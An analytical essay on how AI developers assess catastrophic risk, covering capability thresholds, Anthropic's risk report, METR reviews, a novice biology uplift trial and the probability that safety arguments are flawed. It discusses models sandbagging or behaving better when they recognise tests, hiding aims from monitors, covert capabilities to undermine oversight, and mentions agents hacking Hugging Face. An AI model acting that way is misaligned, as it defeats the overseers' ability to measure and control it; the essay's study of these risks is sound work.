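Another problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns investors that this possibility "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *'Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity'*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but Anthropic also lists as a limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

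GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI safety document quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its scores on the simpler biological tests also fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worried that it might have been sandbagging. A small drop could just as easily come from chance or a real loss of skill, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

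More testing doesn't remove this kind of error. A hypothetical model might do something dangerous in 1% of real situations, but recognise 95% of tests, always behave well in those, and behave as usual in the rest. It would then act dangerously in only 0.05% of tests. A million tests would measure that rate very precisely, but it would still be a twentieth of the real one. To correct the estimate, the evaluator would need to know how often the model recognises a test, and there is no direct record of that if the model doesn't mention it.

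### From ability to harm

Even an accurate measure of a model's full ability is a poor guide to harm if people can't use that ability. Leading AI models beat human experts on some written tests of laboratory know-how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

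The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everybody worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a kind used in gene therapy. The organisers supplied goals but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

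The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
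| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main measure, which means that a gap as small as the one they saw could easily arise by chance if AI made no difference. The result doesn't rule out a real effect, because only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval for the rate with AI runs from 1.6% to 17%, so AI might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them.

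The trial also had little statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% of novices to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. Specialists and superforecasters surveyed in advance also expected too much, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 27% was clearly too high, but the two forecasts imply that AI multiplies success by 2.25, and the trial's interval includes that ratio. The trial therefore didn't rule out the experts' view of how much AI would help.

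The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The ratio of 1.42 in the last row comes from a statistical model that combines all the tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps. Hong and colleagues fitted that model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had chosen in advance. The ratio's range, 0.74 to 2.62, is still the best available figure for uplift in a physical laboratory. Including it would widen the range of a risk estimate by a factor of 3.5, before accounting for uncertainty about attackers, materials or casualties.

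The trial also shows why written tests can exaggerate the help that novices get. The AI models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, although that estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Part of the shortfall is an elicitation gap, which may close as beginners learn to get more out of the same models.

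Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But the models date from mid-2025, and several generations of better ones have followed. Laboratory trials take so long that developers have already replaced the models by the time the results are available.

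Test results and practice also differ in office work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart suggests. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, but many everyday tasks can't be marked that way. These findings don't limit how much harm a model could do, because a model that fails as an employee can still be very good at the few things an attacker needs.

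Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring uplift directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result is more relevant to real research than a benchmark score, but the pilot covered one well-defined task and compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one speeds up research as a whole.

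### What does a threshold say?

How much AI speeds up AI research matters because Anthropic has a capability threshold for it. The worry is that a company whose models improve its next models could make progress faster than anybody can check the results. The threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to manage the risks of its models. The version in effect since July 2026 describes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting it:

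1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
2. The acceleration can plausibly be put down to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

"Twice" is the only number in this definition, and most of the other terms take judgement to apply. Measuring "overall capabilities" requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress. Someone has to decide how long a period of rapid progress must last to count as "sustained", and when AI began to contribute "much". "Plausibly" could mean a one-in-three chance or a near certainty. Anthropic can meet the first condition by expecting a doubling, so a forecast alone could trigger the threshold.

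METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying the company's acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes its finding that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The threshold of 2 lies near the middle of both ranges, so METR could not determine which side the company was on, even with unusually good access. METR's baseline was the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate before AI's contribution was higher than that, the multiple would be lower than 1.9.

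The second condition adds another uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast. This could fall short if the condition requires AI alone to double progress, but could be enough if progress only has to roughly double with AI as the main reason.

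Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't resolve the question either. Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times faster with internal models, but a company's progress also depends on computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, uses a simple formula in which researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally. The rate at which a company improves its algorithms then grows with the square root of the labour:

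speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier ideas would run out sooner. Under the same formula, a 1.8-fold speed-up of all research work, like the one in METR's pilot, would speed up algorithmic progress only 1.3-fold. The formula assumes that labour and computing power matter equally. With a different balance, the same staff survey could put the company well above or below the threshold.

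Informed people have drawn different conclusions about whether Anthropic's models meet the threshold. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its models did not meet the threshold. By early November, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the work. He promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

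Outsiders can't repeat METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that the details would help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's interpretation of the evidence.

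### Crossing without danger, danger without crossing

A capability threshold can be wrong in two ways. A model can cross it without being dangerous, or be dangerous without crossing it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's conclusion. If METR is right on both counts, then in the first case where outsiders closely examined both the threshold and the risk, the models had crossed the threshold while the risk was low.

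An earlier dispute shows how danger could arise without a model crossing a capability threshold. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected that the argument left out large speed-ups that could come before full automation. If a company watched only for full automation, its research could accelerate dangerously while its models remained below the threshold.

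The February argument also relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's report did not justify its conclusion, but METR was willing to accept the conclusion mostly because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

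Anthropic has since changed its thresholds. The August report lists updated versions for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The July definition of dramatic acceleration is based on the pace of progress, so it can cover a speed-up well short of full automation, which METR had identified as a gap. Rewording can improve a threshold, but "below the threshold" meant something different in August than in February, so readers can't use the two verdicts to judge whether the models became more dangerous in between.

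When a company changes a threshold, outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a leading company's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would "modify their threshold or find some other way to ignore this event". Mowshowitz also expects that a company would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hadn't. Both predictions imply that the company's overall impression of the model would decide whether a crossing counted. Mowshowitz wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. An earlier essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the change from version 2.2 of the policy to version 3.0 for breaking promises that people had relied on, and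 calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

To validate a threshold, developers would need to compare models on both sides of it with the harm that followed, and find out how often dangerous models fall below it and harmless ones above it. Outcomes so far provide little evidence of this. Many models have stayed below their thresholds without causing a catastrophe, but they might have been harmless wherever the threshold was set. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer adds safeguards, so the absence of a catastrophe afterwards could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model was never dangerous. To tell which, a developer would have to release some models above the threshold without safeguards, which nobody should do.

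Researchers could validate a biological threshold on a smaller scale by repeating the novice trial with one model just below it and another just above it, to see whether novices are clearly more successful with the second. A rough calculation suggests that for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, each group would need a little over 300 people, four times as many as in the original trial. That would be expensive, but a company that spends billions on training could afford it. The trial would show whether the threshold marks a real change in what people can do, though the number of deaths that would follow from that change would remain a matter of judgement.

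### Thresholds as early triggers

Many of these objections are weaker if a threshold is meant to give early warning rather than measure risk. A town on a river may begin to evacuate when the water reaches four metres at an upstream gauge. The gauge doesn't measure how many houses will flood, and in most years the evacuation may prove unnecessary, but the rule is still sensible if it gives people enough time to leave. On this view, METR's finding in November doesn't count against the threshold, because an early warning is supposed to go off while the risk is still low.

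The defence is a good one, but it means the timing has to be checked instead. A trigger works if developers can notice that a model has crossed the threshold and put the safeguards in place before the danger arrives. The town can check its rule against the dates and heights of past floods. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes, but they can measure how long they take to notice a crossing and respond. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold for automated research. If it doesn't know that it has reached the threshold, those measures may come too late.

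Recognizing that models have crossed a threshold can take months. On November 5, METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed it, 113 days after the date of the models it reviewed. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the historical rate, those 113 days contained more than seven months of progress at the old pace. The faster progress that the threshold is meant to detect also leaves less time to detect it. A lower threshold would give more warning but also more false alarms, and a developer that has explained away several false alarms may do the same with a real one.

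Crossing a trigger threshold also doesn't settle what happens next. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, then released the model with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. This is consistent with using thresholds as triggers, since crossing them was meant to bring in more protection and did. But the case for releasing a model that has crossed a threshold depends on how well the safeguards work, which a capability score doesn't measure.

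## What happens to an estimate when the reasoning behind it may be wrong?

A developer that releases a model above a capability threshold has to argue that its safeguards will hold, and may conclude that the probability of catastrophe is very small. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give a formula that accounts for the chance that such an argument is wrong, and the resulting probability can be far larger than the original estimate.

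### A small number and a larger doubt

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The assessor has calculated P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. Everyone else wants to know P(X), the probability of X whether or not the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and if it is, the risk is 1%. Then:

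P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the assessor's figure, and 99% of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the assessor refined the argument and lowered that figure to one in a billion, the total would fall by only 1%, whereas halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve the total.

Mistakes can also make a risk look too high. But an estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million and too low by much more, so doubt about it raises the total. A 1% chance that the argument is unsound barely changes an estimate of 10%, because the total must still lie between 9.9% and 10.9%. The formula therefore matters most for claims of extreme safety. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.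 No human argument is reliable enough for a number that small to describe the whole risk.

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that top journals get. Retractions undercount serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

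Arguments about AI risk can also be unsound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one was meant to show that a model lacked the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The part they examined had only seven components, but a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in its conclusion. The researchers doubt that developers can reach such confidence in judgements about the future. Even 95% confidence would be too little to support a claim that the risk is one in a million. The 5% chance that the argument is unsound would at least double the total risk, unless the risk in that case was below one in 50,000.

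### The number nobody has

The formula doesn't show how to find P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is unsound. The 1% used for it in the example was an assumption. If it were zero, the total risk would be about one in a million, and if it were 100%, the total would be just over 1%. If we know only that the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, the total could therefore fall anywhere in a ten-thousandfold range.

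An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. The accelerator analysis relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural particle collisions. But nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion a year.

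A sensible value for P(X|not A) is the risk people would estimate if they had never heard the argument. For an asteroid impact, they could base the estimate on the record of past impacts. For a new AI model, they would probably have to ask forecasters for a degree of belief, which the argument was supposed to replace.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use the formula by working backwards from a limit on acceptable risk. They suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the probability would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of destruction given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15%. Supporters of the experiment would then have to defend that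 figure. A regulator could ask the same of an AI developer, who would at least have to state how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument is wrong.

Another remedy is to add a separate argument that holds if the first one fails. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay at once. If that was wrong, they said, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the others fail, so the risk estimate depends much less on any one of them.

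### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies use the same idea when they stack several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but if the safeguards always fail in the same cases, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

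Real safeguards are likely to fall somewhere in between, and a modest doubt about a shared assumption is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, has another AI monitor the answers and checks the model's written reasoning. Each safeguard fails 1% of the time, so if they are independent, all three fail once in a million cases. But all three may depend on the assumption that the model isn't hiding its aims, much as Anthropic's written risk case depends on a central assumption of its own. If there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, and each safeguard then fails half the time, the total is:

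0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.00625

That is one in 160, more than 6,000 times the original figure. Part of the increase comes from each safeguard being less reliable than it seemed, with an average failure rate of 3.45%. But three independent safeguards with that failure rate would all fail only about once in 24,000 cases. The shared assumption makes them fail together about 150 times as often. Tests carried out while the assumption holds would not reveal the problem, because every safeguard would fail 1% of the time, as the company expected.

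Adding another safeguard of the same kind, one that also fails half the time when the assumption is false, would only cut the total from one in 160 to one in 320. A cruder safeguard that fails 20% of the time, whether or not the assumption is true, would cut it to one in 800. This is why Dung and Mai want researchers to favour methods that fail in different circumstances, even if each method is less reliable on its own.

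They checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see how much today's methods have in common. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model are all cheap to use with current models. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early on to pretend to be aligned. Six of the seven techniques can fail if a model behaves well in training but differently in new situations. The comparison rests on theoretical judgement, and nobody has measured how often these techniques fail together. It suggests which shared assumptions to investigate but can't provide figures like the 5% and the one half in the example.

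### Catastrophes missing from the list

The scenarios an estimate leaves out can add more risk than the ones it includes. Suppose an assessor lists 20 routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of one in 100,000, for a total of about one in 5,000. If the unlisted routes have a combined probability of one in 1,000, the true total is about six times the estimate. Better data on the 20 listed routes won't correct this error. Even reactor studies, which cover machines that engineers designed part by part, have left out important events.

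In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Regulators of a new drug usually know what to look for. They may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how much harm it does. With AI, some of the possible catastrophes are unknown, so a list of them can never be complete.

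This is a serious problem for estimates built from scenarios, but less so for direct forecasts. A question about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity defines the event by its result, so it covers routes that nobody has thought of. Forecasters can raise their estimates to allow for those routes, though they may still underrate them because they have to imagine how such a result could come about.

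The remedy that Carpenter and colleagues propose is to write scenarios and then price them:

1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The organisers add the result to the losses from events that have already been seen, publish the new total and start again with another story.

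If underwriters expected a $200 billion disaster once in a thousand years, it would add $200 million to the expected yearly loss. Analysts who use only past events would leave out most of that amount. The proposal separates the writers from the underwriters so that a vivid story doesn't automatically get a high probability.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes an annual exercise in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. But the insurers estimate only the damage if the attack happens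 and don't have to say how likely it is. An estimate of AI risk needs both. The exercise is therefore good evidence that insurers can estimate the losses from an imagined disaster, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate its probability.

*Dark Speculation* also acknowledges that nobody can check an imagined loss against a real one, and that writers may favour stories that resemble familiar ones. An AI system with harmful aims might choose a course of action because nobody had prepared for it. People who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate how much they have missed. The method is still worth trying, since each story can suggest a precaution even if its price is wrong. The method reduces the risk that nobody has listed, but it can't measure how much of that risk remains.

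### Three ways to report the doubt

An assessor who takes these problems seriously has to convey them to whoever makes the decision. Suppose the assessor's best guess is still one in 10,000, but the risk if the argument is unsound could plausibly be anything from 0.1% to 10%. The total could then be anywhere from roughly one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The assessor could report this in three ways:

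| Report | Example | What a decision-maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A wider interval | "We are 90% sure that the risk is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000" | Average over the interval and weigh the expected harm against the benefits |
| A range of probabilities | "Anything from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 is reasonable, and we can't say which values are likelier" | See whether the same choice is best across the whole range |
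| A grade for the strength of knowledge | "One in 10,000, based on weak evidence" | Ask for stronger evidence when more is at stake |

A wider interval is the easiest to use, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. The average will be higher than the best guess, at about 2.7 in 10,000 if the assessor's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But an interval from a simulation usually covers only doubt about the inputs, not about the structure of the calculation, so the assessor has to widen it by judgement to cover mistakes in the argument. Nobody can tell from the average alone whether it came from good data or a guess.

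A range of probabilities keeps that difference visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds a different precise probability. The entry also describes Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about an urn containing 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No precise probability for blue can explain both choices, because red would have to be both more and less likely than blue. The choices make sense if the probability of blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds and people prefer to bet on known odds.

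For an AI release, the range is enough to decide if every member of the committee agrees. They would all approve if the limit were one in 100, and all refuse if it were one in a million. With a limit of one in 10,000, they disagree, and the decision-maker needs a further rule, such as going by the most pessimistic member. Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that even with such a rule, ranges lead to bad choices when decisions come one after another. For example, one bet might win $15 if an event happens and lose $10 if it doesn't, while another does the reverse. Together they guarantee a $5 profit, but someone who thinks the event's probability is anywhere from 10% to 80% might refuse each in turn as too risky. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't shown this. Another problem is that new evidence can make a range wider,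 though Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar effects arise in many other theories of rational belief. Bradley reviews several decision rules in a thesis that favours ranges, and concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty remain difficult.

A separate grade describes the evidence behind an estimate without changing the estimate. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives the example of two patients who each have a two in three chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all agree, while the other's contradict each other. A doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient, even though the probability is the same.

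Hill turns this into a rule that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before anyone acts on it. The assessor gives several nested ranges and has more confidence in the wider ones. A company might use a narrow range, say one in 20,000 to one in 5,000, to decide whether 50 trusted testers can try a model. Before a public release, it would use the wide range and have to justify the release even if the probability were one in 1,000. How quickly the required confidence should rise with the stakes depends on how cautious the decision-maker is, and evidence can't settle that.

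Philosophers and decision theorists, including Hill, have argued over whether a similar system would suit the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which grade both likelihood and confidence. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the panel couldn't apply the proposed system coherently and might mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) answer another critical comment by defending giving a less precise estimate to gain confidence. AI developers face the same choice. As Barrett and colleagues note, developers can claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all, or make a weaker but better-supported claim about the chance of large losses. For a catastrophic risk, the weaker claim is more useful if it is still strong enough to show that the risk is within the limit.

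All three kinds of report are open to a further doubt. If an assessor gives a 1% chance that an argument is unsound, somebody can ask how reliable the 1% is, then how reliable that answer is, and so on without end. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg accept that no argument, including theirs, can fully allow for its own mistakes. But further doubts can stop affecting the decision. Suppose the limit is one in 100,000, and allowing for mistakes has raised an estimate from one in a million to one in 10,000. A critic who thinks there is a 50% chance that the original estimate was right still gets about one in 20,000, five times the limit. The critic would have to be more than 90% sure of the original to get below the limit. An approval can be just as secure if the limit is high enough. With a limit of 5%, a 1% chance of a mistake can't change the decision, because it adds at most one percentage point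 to the risk. Limits for catastrophes are usually far lower than that, so a developer seeking approval would also have to defend a low value for P(X|not A).

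## What did Anthropic's written risk case make checkable?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. The company had begun writing such documents partly because its capability thresholds were getting hard to apply. In a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". A written case can be an improvement even without a probability, if other people can use it to find mistakes in the reasoning.

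The August report deals with misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment has the most explicit structure and covers the models that existed on July 15, especially Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally.

### How the case divides the risk

Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, is stricter than the loose sense, in which a model pursues something its developer doesn't want. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Understanding the computation might take tools that don't exist yet. It counts as misaligned even if nobody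 can observe it, so Anthropic is trying to estimate something it can't fully observe.

The risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. Anthropic splits it into three parts:

total risk = risk through eight listed pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Misalignment is "engineered" if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose. The other two parts concern misalignment that emerges by itself in training. The eight pathways form four pairs, in which models could hold back on safety research or undermine it, help later misaligned models, operate outside the company's control, or interfere with other AI developers and with governments.

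Anthropic then divides the risk through the listed pathways by type of misalignment:

- Known misalignment is a kind that the company has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a wide range of situations, so it should show up in training or tests.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances, so tests could plausibly miss it.

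For each type, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

Anthropic's ratings for these factors are words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
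| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, with the probability included | Low |

Mowshowitz calls the equations accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in them. The equations are still useful for locating a disagreement. For example, a critic might accept that known misalignment does little harm but dispute how much of the harm from unknown misalignment the safeguards would prevent. But nobody can test an equation that is true whatever the models do, so the case for low risk depends on the ratings.

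### Which ratings have data behind them?

Anthropic has data relevant to several of the factors but doesn't convert the data into probabilities. It has observed known misalignment directly. It has tested whether its models can act against oversight without leaving signs, and how well its monitoring works. Its researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models, whose bad behaviour was easy to spot. From this, they inferred that such broad misalignment was unlikely to arise by accident and would be visible if it did. Anthropic became less confident of this after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so at least one of the claims can be checked against evidence from outside the company.

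Other ratings rest almost entirely on judgement. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low because it would be difficult to cause undetected and few people would have a motive. It rates the risk through unlisted pathways as low because its staff thought hard about what could go wrong and arrived at those eight. Mowshowitz objects that the dangers a company has prepared for are a poor guide to the ones it hasn't thought of. Showing that the eight pathways are safe is useful, but it is very weak evidence that unlisted ones are safe too.

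None of the words has a strict numerical definition, as Mowshowitz also points out, so multiplying them can give very different results. Known misalignment, for example, certainly occurs, so its risk is the expected harm, as a share of a full catastrophe, multiplied by the share not prevented. If "low" means 10% for both, the product is 1%, but if it means 1% for both, the product is 0.01%. Two readers could therefore agree with every rating in the table and still differ by a factor of a hundred on this part of the risk.

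Combining arguments causes a similar problem. Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" from four separate arguments, two of which it rates as supporting "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these terms mean 10% and 30%, and that each argument alone would move someone from even odds to that figure. If the four arguments are independent, the combined probability is about 0.23%. If the other three add nothing to the strongest, it is 10%. The arguments overlap at least partly, because the good record of earlier models and the good results in alignment tests both count for much less if Anthropic would have missed misbehaviour. Whether "very unlikely" is justified therefore depends on how much the arguments overlap, which the ratings don't show.

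Even without numbers, readers can check whether the total risk is rated at least as high as its largest part, since no part can be negative. Mowshowitz notes that if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total must be at least "low". Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company could reasonably reply that it meant only the risk through the listed pathways, or that it was using "low" loosely in one place and as a grade in another, but either reply would show that the scale needs a definition. Readers could raise the question only because Anthropic had written the parts down separately.

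### The claim that carries most of the weight

The first of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A covert capability is an ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate its models and limit the harm they do. This claim lets Anthropic treat the absence of bad signs as evidence that nothing is wrong, but it doesn't give a value for any factor in the equations.

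An invented example shows how much the remaining risk depends on the covert-capabilities claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and the company looks for signs of one and finds none. If it would have noticed a real problem 95% of the time, the chance that the model has one falls to about 0.55%. If it would have noticed only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8.2%, roughly 15 times as high. If the company is 90% sure that the 95% figure is right, and the 20% figure is right otherwise, the chance is about 1.4%. A 10% doubt about the claim therefore more than doubles the risk.

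If the claim is false, the damage spreads through most of the argument:

- Harm from known misalignment may look low only because Anthropic has seen the harmless part of it.
- The clean records of earlier models, and good results in alignment tests, no longer show that pervasive or context-dependent misalignment is rare.
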